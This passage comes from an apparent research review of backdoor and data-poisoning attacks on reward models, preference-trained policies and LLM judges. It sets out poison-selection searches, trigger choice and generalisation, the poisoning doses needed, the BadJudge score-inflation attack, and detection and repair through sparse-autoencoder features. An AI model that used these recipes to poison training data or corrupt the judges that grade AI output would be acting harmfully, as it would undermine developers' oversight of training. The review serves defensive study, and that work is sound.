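Larger gains seem to require a more deliberate search. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can flip labels but can't change any text. The attacker wants the reward model to give a high score to one particular response, or a low score to a response it would otherwise favor. The attack has no secret trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but it is still the clearest evidence that which labels are flipped matters for reward models.

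To promote c, the attacker finds comparisons whose losing response resembles c and flips their labels. Wu and colleagues tried several measures of similarity, including the distance ‖φ(c) − φ(y)‖, where y is the losing response and φ is the network's internal representation of a text, and the difference |r(c) − r(y)| between the two scores under a clean reward model. A flipped label raises the score of the response that should have lost, along with the scores of similar responses, so flipping labels on near copies of c raises c's score too.

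They also developed a more principled method that treats each label as a continuous variable, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the trained model, and flips the most influential labels. This calculation involves the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which made it impractical for a large language model.

The simpler method was enough for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model. Wu and colleagues used about 30,000 comparisons on harmlessness and chose the hardest targets, promoting the response that a clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. With 0.3% of the labels flipped, or about 90, both attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and overall accuracy changed little. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

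They attribute the result mainly to the data. The comparisons involve a limited set of prompts and responses, so the same response appears many times, and an attacker can turn most of its losses into wins with a few dozen changes. Other tasks were harder to attack. For a product review reward model, reaching the same success rate required poisoning 5% of the comparisons. On two of three simulated robot tasks, attacks to promote a target succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% poisoned. The 0.3% figure therefore depends as much on how repetitive the dataset was as on reward models themselves.

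Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied backdoors with triggers, but in supervised fine-tuning. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples they used. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3 8B, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

One of the backdoors made the model refuse any request that came with a certain date. With four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, random selections worked 4% of the time on average, while the selection found by their search worked 72% of the time. The search has four steps:

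1. Fine-tune the model on about 500 random poison sets, one at a time, and measure how well each backdoor works.
2. Train a small network to predict the success rate from the text of the poison set.
3. Use this network to score half a million new sets, and test about ten of them, mostly the most promising, by actually fine-tuning on them.
4. Add the results to the small network's training data and repeat.

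The search considers whole sets because examples affect one another. For the refusal backdoor, a set built one example at a time had no effect with two examples, worked 33% of the time with three, and worked 76% of the time with four. Four copies of the best single example didn't work at all. The best sets covered varied topics such as astronomy and literature, which fits the explanation suggested above for why random selection worked at 0.5%.

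None of this work involved reward models, but it may explain why careful selection showed no clear benefit in the earlier results. Rando and Tramèr selected comparisons by gap size, which ranks them one by one, and Muhamed and colleagues found that such rankings often miss the strongest sets. If the selection rule was too simple, a skilled attacker would need fewer than 212 comparisons.

Such an attacker would have to train and test a reward model of their own hundreds of times. They might save money by searching on a small scale first, since the sets that Muhamed and colleagues chose using a small network trained on short runs also worked well in longer ones. The sets transferred less reliably between models. Those chosen for LLaMA-3 8B beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on four of nine for the third.

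### Does the count or the percentage matter?

Suppose a developer has a million comparisons instead of 42,500. If the attacker needs to poison 0.5% of the data, they have to supply 5,000 poisoned comparisons. If they need a fixed number, 212 would still be enough, although that is only 0.02% of the total. Collecting more clean data is a defense only in the first case. In the second, collecting more data may even give the attacker more chances to insert poisoned comparisons.

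Rando and Tramèr always used the same dataset to train their reward models, so the number and percentage of poisoned comparisons rose together, and we can't tell from the results which matters more. They do suggest that the percentage matters more when training a policy, because two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, although the policy saw more poisoned prompts in total. But the second pass only repeated prompts that the policy had already seen.

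The evidence for language models is better, and most of it suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

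The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to reward-model training. They taught Llama-3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

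*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for models that use software tools. Its 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

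The number of poisoned examples needed varies between studies. It was 250 documents in one, 750 or more examples in another and as few as two in some of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studied small poisoned add-ons to language models, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 or fewer. Each number depends on the task, the training method and the standard of success. The claim is only that, within one setting, the number stays roughly the same as the clean data grows.

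There is also evidence that even this does not always hold. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data while keeping their poison sets fixed. The attack's success rate fell to zero when every training step used the whole dataset, but some runs still reached up to 71% when each step used a small batch, as is normal in practice. The poison sets contained only a handful of examples, so they were probably already close to the minimum.

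In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after further training that ended with reinforcement learning. For the largest model, which read 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the lower rate would be about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two studies planted different behaviors, but the comparison suggests that planting a backdoor may take far less poisoned data than making it last. Souly and colleagues also found that their pretraining backdoors didn't survive later training.

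### Would a fixed number work for comparisons?

Souly and colleagues didn't test reward models, and they note that earlier work on poisoning RLHF didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Whether their result carries over to reward models depends on several conditions.

A fixed number of poisoned comparisons remains enough as the dataset grows only if the trigger stays rare. In the toy model, the number needed for a given response-side bonus is proportional to the number of times the trigger occurs naturally in the dataset. An everyday word occurs about ten times as often in a dataset ten times larger, so an attacker who uses one as the trigger has to poison about the same percentage of comparisons. A string like "SUDO" stays rare however large the dataset is, so the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset.

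The additional honest comparisons also must not work against the backdoor in some other way. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, most of the added data consisted of harmless requests with ordinary answers. There were always as many examples teaching the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger as there were poisoned examples. In a larger set of harmlessness comparisons, by contrast, every honest comparison would teach the reward model to prefer the harmless reply, which is the preference the trigger is supposed to reverse. This wouldn't weaken the backdoor in the toy model, since honest comparisons don't affect c. In a network, where the same weights serve many purposes, the added comparisons might weaken the reversal.

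Training settings could also affect how many poisoned comparisons are enough. Networks usually learn from batches of examples and average the gradients within each batch, so a poisoned comparison contributes 1/32 of the average in a batch of 32 but only 1/512 in a batch of 512. If developers with more data also use larger batches, each poisoned comparison has less effect on its training step unless they raise the learning rate. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect that a network needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison.

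Even if the number of poisoned comparisons needed is constant, it may be larger than the number of poisoned examples needed in supervised fine-tuning. A fine-tuning example specifies every word of the answer, whereas a comparison provides only a single label. Reversing a judgment for any harmful prompt may also be harder to learn than producing gibberish or a fixed refusal. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

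The toy model and the fine-tuning results both suggest that, for a rare trigger, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data. It is reasonable to guess that the same is true of reward models, but nobody seems to have tested it. A direct test would keep the same 212 poisoned comparisons and vary the number of honest ones from a few thousand to several hundred thousand.

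### Newer reward models

Research since 2023 has tested newer models but added little about how much poisoned data an attack needs. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same harmlessness comparisons and the same kind of attack on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its attacker can deliberately poison supervised fine-tuning and then the reward model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the poisoned replies also ended up in the fine-tuning data, but only as a side effect. Poisoning a little data at each stage might achieve what would otherwise require poisoning a lot at one.

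*SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into features, to choose which comparisons in a reward model's safety data to poison or clean up. Like Wu and colleagues' work, it is about how to choose comparisons, not how to plant a trigger.

The 13B model from 2023 still seems to be the largest reward model for which anyone has published how much poisoned data a trigger needs. The results for language models give no reason to expect larger reward models to be safer. The add-on experiments even suggest that larger models may need fewer poisoned examples, but they covered only two model sizes.

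Summaries give different minimums for the share of poisoned data, partly because they mix attacks with different goals. *GREAT* puts the share in earlier work at 1% to 5%, a range that includes attacks on both policies and reward models. *SAFER* cites 0.5% for a backdoor planted through direct preference optimization and 0.3% for Wu and colleagues' attack, which uses no trigger. The 1% figure also appears in work on judges that write out their verdicts.

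The table lists the smallest dose at which each study reported success. Several of the studies didn't try smaller doses, so the true minimums may be lower. The last two rows are for language models, for comparison.

| Study | Model | Trigger placement | What the attacker controls | Smallest effective dose | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 reward models, 7B and 13B | Prompt | Prompts and labels | 0.5% (212 comparisons) | Accuracy with the trigger fell to 42.5% and 45.1% |
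| Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 and LLaMA reward models, 0.1B and 7B | Response | Responses and labels | 1% | Model picked the triggered response 85% to 89% of the time |
| Duan and colleagues | Reward model for pictures | Word in the prompt, combined with an object in the picture | Prompts and pictures, with correct labels | 3% | Attacker's picture scored 0.90 to 0.98 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 |
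| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA reward model, 7B | No trigger | Labels only | 0.3% (about 90 comparisons) | 100% success in promoting or demoting a chosen response |
| Souly and colleagues | Language models, 0.6B to 13B, trained from scratch | Text before the model's output | Whole documents | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Muhamed and colleagues | LLaMA-3 language model, 8B, fine-tuned | Prompt | Whole examples, selected by search | 2 examples among 100 clean ones | Model agreed to 67% of harmful requests with the trigger |

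## What does the reward model treat as the trigger, and when does it fire by accident?

An attacker plants one string, but the rule the reward model learns from the poisoned comparisons may be broader. After training on prompts that end in "SUDO", the model may react to that exact word, to any odd word in capitals, or to anything that seems out of place at the end of a prompt. These rules fit the poisoned data equally well, so distinguishing them requires testing the trigger on new subjects, changing it, or leaving it out. A broad rule helps an attacker who needs the trigger to work despite typos and rewording, but it also makes false activations more likely, which could expose the backdoor.

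### The same trigger on a new subject

Rando and Tramèr poisoned only comparisons about harmlessness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested their published 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained with 10% poisoned data, on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt language models into repeating common falsehoods. In each comparison, the better answer was the dataset's own best answer, and the worse one came from a Llama language model. The Llama answer counted as wrong if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answers was too low.

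Without the trigger, the reward model ranked 63.6% of these comparisons correctly. Adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 96.9% of those correct rankings, compared with 92.5% on the harmlessness comparisons. The backdoor therefore worked at least as well on these comparisons, even though the poisoned data never covered their subject.

The 92.5% is a direct count. It refines the previous section's estimate of 97%, which was based on accuracies and assumed that the trigger reverses wrong rankings as often as correct ones. Combined with Rando and Tramèr's accuracies, the direct count implies that the trigger reversed only about 84% of the wrong rankings.

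The truthfulness result suggests that "SUDO" reverses more than the preference for harmless answers. The reward model was not trained on comparisons about truthfulness, so it probably ranked the answers by some general measure of quality that it also used for harmlessness, and the trigger reversed that measure. But the answers in TruthfulQA comparisons can differ in more than truth. In the example about peaches, the correct answer is a full sentence and the wrong one is the single word "Georgia", so the trigger may have reversed a preference for complete, careful answers. To tell whether the trigger reversed a preference for truth or for completeness and care, a tester would need pairs of answers with the same wording except for one changed fact.

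### Which strings can an attacker plant?

Rando and Tramèr also tried two other triggers, the long made-up word "SuperGodModeActivated" and a jumble of digits and punctuation. They trained a separate reward model for each string and tested it with that same string. The experiment shows that an attacker can plant almost any odd string, but not whether a model trained on one string reacts to another or to a misspelling of its own trigger.

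Accidental triggering is a practical concern for two of Rando and Tramèr's strings, because people write dollar signs in prices and some type several question marks when they are impatient. The paper reports accuracy averaged over all ordinary test prompts, so that figure would hardly change if the model with the dollar-sign trigger misjudged the few prompts that mention a price.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences between trigger strings. It used direct preference optimization, so its results concern policies, not reward models. One experiment poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make the policy mention Tesla whenever the trigger followed the user's question. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned policy mentioned Tesla than an unpoisoned one.

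| Trigger | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| energy saving mode | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| take a nap | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| think | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| ..... | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| please | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| What do you think? | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| :) | 5.1 | 48.3 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that triggers work best when they don't fit the surrounding text. "Please" was a weak trigger, as the toy model predicts for a common word. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a smiley was a weaker trigger than the word "think" in both models, even though it is presumably rarer.

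It isn't clear why Rando and Tramèr saw no such differences, but it may be because none of their strings was an everyday word. A policy also has more to learn than a reward model, because it has to produce the attacker's text as well as detect the trigger.

### Triggers that were never in the poisoned data

Fu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor extends to triggers that were not in the training data. They added a line such as "Current year: 2024" to every prompt. The year was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned comparisons, which were again 3% of the data, and 2022 or 2023 in the rest. The poison was meant to make the policy less helpful. The researchers then tried years that appeared nowhere in training and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to score the answers for helpfulness.

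| Year in the prompt | Use in training | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | Clean data | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| 2023 | Clean data | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned data | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned data | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The attacker planted two years as triggers, and the policies learned something like "after 2023". The clean comparisons probably matter as much as the poisoned ones, because they also contained years and the policies could learn from them which years should have no effect. If the clean prompts had contained no years, "the prompt states a year" would have fitted the data just as well, and 2020 might have set off the backdoor. An attacker who wants a precise trigger could add correctly labeled comparisons that contain near misses.

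Version numbers gave a similar result. The clean data used versions 0.8 and 0.9, and the poisoned data used 1.1 and 1.2. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 also set off the backdoor, but 0.6 and 0.7 didn't. A simple rule such as "the version starts with 1" would explain this, so the policies may not have learned anything about the order of versions.

The effect also doesn't always fade with distance from the planted trigger. It did fade for version numbers in Llama-3, where helpfulness was 50.1 at version 1.1 and 56.3 at 1.4, compared with about 63 for the clean versions. But when the attack targeted truthfulness, the unseen years lowered Llama-3's score more than the planted ones. Its truthfulness score was 62.5 for 2024 and 57.7 for 2025, then 53.5 for 2026 and 52.5 for 2027.

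*GREAT* describes an attack that aims for this kind of spread. Its trigger is any angry sentence, and the backdoor should make a policy comply with violent requests from users who sound angry. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry sentences, on topics from sports to legal disputes, and set 560 aside for testing. The attack then chooses which of the rest to plant:

1. The language model under attack converts each sentence into a list of numbers.
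2. A standard compression method, principal component analysis, reduces each list to the ten directions in which the sentences vary most.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar sentences.
4. The attacker takes the sentence nearest the center of each group, adds these sentences to violent prompts, and labels the more harmful response as preferred.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons for Llama-3.1 8B with 2,000 sentences chosen this way. After direct preference optimization, the policy gave harmful answers to 86.1% of violent requests with a planted sentence and 85.6% with an unseen one. When they picked the 2,000 sentences at random, the rates were 82.6% and 63.4%. For angry sentences on entirely new topics, the rate was 86.9% with chosen sentences and 59.0% with random ones. Choosing representative examples evidently matters more for unseen triggers than for planted ones.

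The backdoor also worked when the anger came later in a conversation. The researchers made violent requests without a trigger, waited for a refusal, and then replied with an angry remark. The policy gave in within three attempts 75% of the time. Some policies without a backdoor might also give in to a persistent user, so this figure needs a comparison with calm replies.

It is also unclear whether anger itself is the trigger. The tests vary the topic and wording of the angry sentences, but the results don't include calm or cheerful sentences of the same length. If those also worked as triggers, the policy would have learned to respond to any extra sentence added to the request.

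Most of these experiments don't use a reward model. In one set of runs in *GREAT*, the researchers trained a reward model on the poisoned comparisons and then trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimization. With 10% poison, Llama-3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 74.5% of violent requests with planted sentences and 75.4% of those with unseen ones. This suggests that a reward model can learn an emotion as a trigger. But the researchers measured only the policy's answers, so the generalization may have happened in the reward model, the policy, or both.

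The closest evidence for planted words is Duan and colleagues' test on image models, which also measured the policy rather than the reward model. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "elderly" for "old", weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Text without the trigger

The trigger in *RLHFPoison* is a question that begins with "How", which is meant to produce a longer answer. The attacker only swaps labels. They find "How" questions where annotators preferred the shorter response, discard those where a clean reward model scores the two responses very differently, and swap the labels on the ones with the largest difference in length. Ordinary users will set off this trigger constantly, so the backdoor is hardly secret. A false activation would be a longer answer to a question that doesn't begin with "How".

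The last row of the table gives the unrounded values of the success rates mentioned earlier, 70.15% and 54.37%. The other rows show how the reward model treated long responses and how long the policy's answers were, in tokens.

| Measure | "How" questions | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward model scores the longer response higher | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| Poisoned reward model scores the longer response higher | 64.8% | 44.3% |
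| Average answer of the clean policy | 65.3 tokens | 62.3 tokens |
| Average answer of the poisoned policy | 80.8 tokens | 71.1 tokens |
| Poisoned policy's answer is longer than the clean policy's | 70.2% | 54.4% |

50% is the wrong baseline for measuring leakage from the 54.37% figure. When two policies give answers of equal length, neither answer is longer, and short refusals may often match in length. Separately trained policies can also differ in length by chance. In a comparison attack that swapped labels on randomly chosen "How" questions, the policy wrote 61.3 tokens on average on other prompts, almost the same as the clean policy, yet its answer was the longer one only 37.6% of the time. If the true baseline is near 38%, the leakage is much larger than the four points that a 50% baseline implies.

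The average lengths also suggest leakage. The poisoned policy's answers were 15.6 tokens longer than the clean policy's for "How" questions and 8.8 tokens longer for other prompts, so the effect without the trigger was more than half as large as with it. A firm conclusion would require training several clean policies from different random starting points to measure how much their average answer length varies.

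The reward model's preference for longer responses nearly doubled on "How" questions but rose by less than a point on other prompts. If the leakage is real, it probably arose while the policy was training, perhaps because a policy that learns to write more in one situation tends to write more in others. The 54.37% is therefore weak evidence about false activation in the reward model. The reward model's own figures are better evidence, and they show almost no false activation on average.

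Fu and colleagues measured something similar for policies. Their stealthiness score compares a poisoned policy with a clean one on prompts without the trigger, and the two were usually within two percentage points of each other. An exception was Llama-2 13B after an attack meant to make it mention Starbucks. With the trigger, it did so 25 points more often than the clean policy, and without the trigger, its rate still differed by 16 points. The score doesn't show the direction of the difference, but an increase is far more likely because an assistant rarely has reason to mention Starbucks.

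Harmful backdoors may also affect prompts that lack the trigger. *GREAT* reports that Llama-3.1 8B, with 1% of its data poisoned using only "SUDO", gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests that came with an angry sentence instead. There is no figure for an unpoisoned policy, so most of this could be ordinary weakness in its safety training. Comparing poisoning rates is more informative. Raising the rate from 1% to 10% increased harmful answers to the angry requests by 3 to 12 points in the three policies tested, and to normal inputs by 4 to 5 points, so some of the extra poison evidently affected prompts without "SUDO". It is unclear from these rates whether other text set off the backdoor or the policies became a little less likely to refuse anything.

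### Looking for the trigger inside the reward model

Scores and answers show that a backdoor has fired, but not what the network detected. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for the trigger in the network's internal activity, using the same published "SUDO" model. The method has four steps:

1. Record the activity at the network's twelfth layer for every token of a response. Each token gives a list of numbers, h.
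2. Use a sparse autoencoder to convert h into 16,384 features, z, none of which can be negative.
3. Average each feature over the tokens of the response. For the two responses in a comparison, take the absolute difference between their averages, feature by feature.
4. Train a small neural network on these differences to distinguish comparisons with the trigger from the same comparisons without it.

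The researchers trained the autoencoder beforehand on text from Anthropic's dataset. It has to rebuild h from z, and its training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the features in z),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes lost information and the second penalizes using many features, with λ setting the balance. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognizable thing, such as the presence of a trigger, whereas a single number in h mixes many things together.

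On Anthropic's comparisons, the classifier identified 92.7% of cases correctly from the features and 54.3% from the raw activity; guessing would give 50%. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%. The researchers kept only comparisons that the reward model ranked correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it, so these rates don't cover cases where the trigger had a weaker effect.

In one control, a classifier trained on a compressed version of the raw activity was right only 34.5% of the time, far worse than guessing. The random split into training and test data may be the cause. If the same comparison appeared with the trigger in one set and without it in the other, a classifier that had memorized the training version would mislabel the test version, because the two look nearly identical in the raw activity. In that case, the raw activity may contain more information about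 the trigger than the 54.3% figure suggests.

A detector with 92.7% accuracy would also be hard to use. If one comparison in 10,000 contained the trigger, and the detector had the same error rate on comparisons with and without the trigger, it would raise about 730 false alarms for every real trigger.

The second half of the study tries to undo the backdoor without retraining the reward model. One method, feature steering, finds the features that the trigger activates and switches them off. For each feature, the researchers calculated the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it, then selected the 200 features with the largest increase. When the reward model scores a new response, the method replaces its activity at the twelfth layer with

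ĥ + Σ (η − 1) zⱼ wⱼ,

where the sum runs over the 200 features and wⱼ is what feature j contributes to the rebuilt activity. With η close to zero, as in the main experiment, this removes their contributions almost entirely. The remaining layers then calculate the score as usual.

The other method, residual correction, adds a learned adjustment to the final score without changing the network's activity. The adjustment is a weighted sum of the features. Training chooses the weights to restore the correct order in triggered comparisons, and penalizes any adjustment to comparisons without the trigger.

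| Method | Reversed rankings restored, Anthropic | Reversed rankings restored, TruthfulQA | Correct rankings kept without the trigger, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the 200 selected features | 95.1% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Switching off 200 random features | 14.1% | Not reported | 95.8% |
| Learned adjustment to the score | 21.3% | 91.5% | 97.7% |

Switching off the 200 selected features restores most of the rankings, while switching off 200 random ones disturbs the network without restoring them. The signal from "SUDO" therefore seems to be concentrated in about 1% of the features. Switching off the selected features also spoiled 4.4% of the rankings that were correct without the trigger.

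In the toy model, a trigger in the prompt reverses the weight on quality, which may explain why the learned adjustment does so badly on Anthropic's comparisons. To undo the reversal, an adjustment has to favor the better response when the trigger is present and do nothing otherwise. A weighted sum gives each feature the same weight whether or not the trigger is present, so it can do this only if the features already combine quality with the trigger. Steering avoids the problem by removing the trigger's signal before the later layers can use it. On TruthfulQA, the better answers may differ from the worse ones in a more uniform way, which a fixed set of weights can capture. The 21.3% comes from a fairly short training run, so longer training might improve it.

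Both methods, like the classifier, need examples with the trigger for calibration. Someone who has those examples already knows the trigger, or at least has a collection of inputs that set it off, and could delete it from the prompts. The study tests one backdoored model with one trigger, at the highest dose that Rando and Tramèr used, and doesn't test altered versions of "SUDO". In other tests, on an unpoisoned reward model and with manipulations other than backdoors, detection was less accurate when the wording differed from the calibration examples. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% on paraphrases by a different language model.

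### How to measure false activation

High accuracy on clean data is the usual evidence that a backdoor doesn't fire on ordinary prompts, but this test can miss occasional misfires. Even completely reversing the preferences of a reward model with 74% accuracy lowers its accuracy by only 48 points. If the backdoor fired on 2% of ordinary prompts, overall accuracy would therefore fall by about one point, which is roughly the sampling error in Rando and Tramèr's test.

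A better test would start with near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger without containing it. For "SUDO" at the end of a prompt, useful near misses include:

- the same word in lower case, misspelled or with spaces between the letters
- the word in the middle of the prompt, or in one of the responses
- other short words in capitals, such as "NASA", at the end of the prompt
- ordinary questions about the Linux command "sudo"

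The tester adds each near miss to comparisons whose correct order is known and counts how many correct rankings it reverses. Some would reverse in any reward model, because two responses with nearly equal scores can swap places after any small change to the prompt. The tester therefore needs an unpoisoned model trained in the same way, and should calculate

false activation rate = (share reversed in the poisoned model) − (share reversed in the unpoisoned model).

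It is best to report how often each near miss sets off the backdoor, since an average could hide one string that does so every time. The change in the score margin is also worth recording, since a near miss may shrink the margin without reversing the ranking.

The other half of the test uses natural text with nothing added. The tester compares the rankings of the poisoned and unpoisoned models on a large, varied set of prompts and reads the cases where they disagree. The set has to be large because rare activations are easy to miss. If 3,000 prompts produce no false activation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

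Existing studies have run parts of this test. Fu and colleagues came closest to testing near misses in their experiment with years, because 2022 and 2023 differ from the planted triggers by one digit. However, they measured policies, and those two years were in the training data. Their stealthiness score and the figures for normal inputs in *GREAT* cover natural text, again for policies. For reward models, Rando and Tramèr report clean accuracy, and *RLHFPoison* reports the preference for length on prompts without "How". Neither study tried altered triggers. Rando and Tramèr have released their poisoned reward models, so the missing test would need only new prompts and a few hours of scoring.

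## Can judges that write out verdicts, and models that grade each step, be backdoored too?

An attacker can backdoor a judge that writes out its verdicts. In the main experiment, a two-letter trigger word raised a judge's average score for one model's answers from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. For process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response, several searches found no experiment in which anyone planted a backdoor. A trigger's effect on these models would depend largely on how developers combine the step scores.

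### How a written verdict differs from a bare score

An ordinary reward model returns only a number, but a generative reward model, or LLM judge, is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many responses they read at once. A pointwise judge rates one, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. Some judges are general-purpose language models that follow a grading prompt, so there is no grading data to poison. Others learn from examples of grading, which an attacker can tamper with much as they would with preference comparisons.

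Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, studied judges trained on such examples. For a pointwise judge, each example has six parts:

- an instruction, such as a user's question
- a response to it
- a reference answer
- a rubric, which sets out the grading criteria
- written feedback on the response
- a score from 1 to 5

The judge reads the first four parts and learns to write the last two. Training minimizes

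L = −Σ log p( wₜ | the four inputs, w₁ … wₜ₋₁ ),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the feedback and the score. An attacker can put a trigger in any of the inputs and change the score that goes with it.

A pointwise judge learns from one response at a time, so a bonus that two responses share doesn't cancel out as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. The judge can therefore learn to write "5" whenever a certain word appears, regardless of its position.

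Suppose a judge gives poor responses an average of 1.6 and writes "5" for 1% of them. If the trigger multiplies the odds of "5" by e⁸, or about 2,981, the judge will write it about 97% of the time, and the average will rise to 4.9. These numbers are invented, but the measured ones were similar.

### The BadJudge experiment

Tong and colleagues imagine a developer whose model competes in a contest decided by a judge. The developer trains the model to include the trigger in every answer, whereas in RLHF the trigger appears only by chance.

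The contestant was Llama-3-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on conversations that all contained the trigger. The judge was Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples from Feedback-Collection, a public dataset of graded responses, after poisoning 10% of the examples. The contestant then answered 80 questions from MT-Bench, a standard set of test prompts for chat models, and the judge scored the answers.

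Tong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the judge's training data:

- With minimal access, the attacker can edit texts but can't change scores or choose which examples enter the dataset. The researchers took a random subset and added the trigger only to responses that already had the top score.
- With partial access, the attacker adds the trigger to a random subset and also changes the scores to 5.
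- With full access, the attacker also chooses the examples, and picks only those with scores below 5.

They also tried three triggers: the rare word "cf", a distinctive writing style and an unusual sentence structure. In the table, "before" means an unpoisoned judge. Clean accuracy is how often the judge gave an untriggered answer exactly the same score as OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. It was 42.5% for the unpoisoned judge.

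| Trigger | Access | Average score, before → after | Top scores, before → after | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% | 55.0% |
| Rare word | Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Rare word | Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Style | Minimal | 1.55 → 1.24 | 0% → 0% | 47.5% |
| Style | Partial | 2.38 → 4.62 | 13.8% → 85.0% | 23.8% |
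| Style | Full | 1.77 → 4.00 | 5.0% → 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Sentence structure | Minimal | 1.39 → 1.34 | 0% → 0% | 51.2% |
| Sentence structure | Partial | 1.38 → 1.70 | 0% → 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Sentence structure | Full | 1.77 → 4.71 | 5.0% → 87.5% | 25.0% |

With minimal access, the rare word raised scores by one point on average, but only one answer in 80 received a 5. The other two triggers did not raise scores. This fits the earlier argument that a model learns little about a trigger from correct labels.

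The paper's conclusion that the attack gets stronger with more access holds for the rare word and the sentence structure, but not for the style trigger, which worked better with partial access than with full access. The large gap for the rare word is also hard to explain. Top scores rose to 25% with partial access and 93.8% with full access, although the trigger always came with a 5 in both cases. The number of changed scores was also similar. Scores in Feedback-Collection are evenly spread, so about a fifth of a random subset already has the top score, which means the partial attack changed about 8,000 scores and the full attack about 10,000.

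The researchers link the three levels of access to poisoned web pages, dishonest annotators and downloaded model weights. The web comparison is loose because they edited the judge's fine-tuning data, not the web text that a language model first learns from. Full access could also describe someone who publishes a grading dataset. Someone who uploads a finished judge wouldn't need to limit the poisoning rate, since nobody else sees the training data.

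### How little poison is enough?

In the detailed results, poisoning 1% of the data raised the contestant's average score from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double rather than the tripling claimed in the abstract. The share of answers given the top score rose from 2.5% to 76.3%. The attacker had full access in this run, and so chose about 1,000 examples and changed their scores. There is no figure for an annotator who can't choose the examples. The attack also halved the judge's clean accuracy, from 45.0% to 22.5%, whereas Rando and Tramèr's reward models lost almost none at the same poisoning rate.

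Top scores fell to 67.5% at a poisoning rate of 2%, then rose to 95% at 5%. The dip probably reflects considerable random variation between training runs rather than a real effect of the poisoning rate.

Other judges were vulnerable too. When the attacker had full access, poisoned 10% of the training data and used the rare word as the trigger, a judge based on Qwen1.5-7B gave the top score to 90% of answers, and one based on Llama-3-8B gave it to 78.8%. Tong and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B to give the lowest score when the trigger appeared, which an attacker could use to sabotage a competitor. The share of answers given the lowest score rose from 68.8% to 96.2%, but the average score fell by only 0.4 points because it was already so low.

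### Triggers in the response, instruction or rubric

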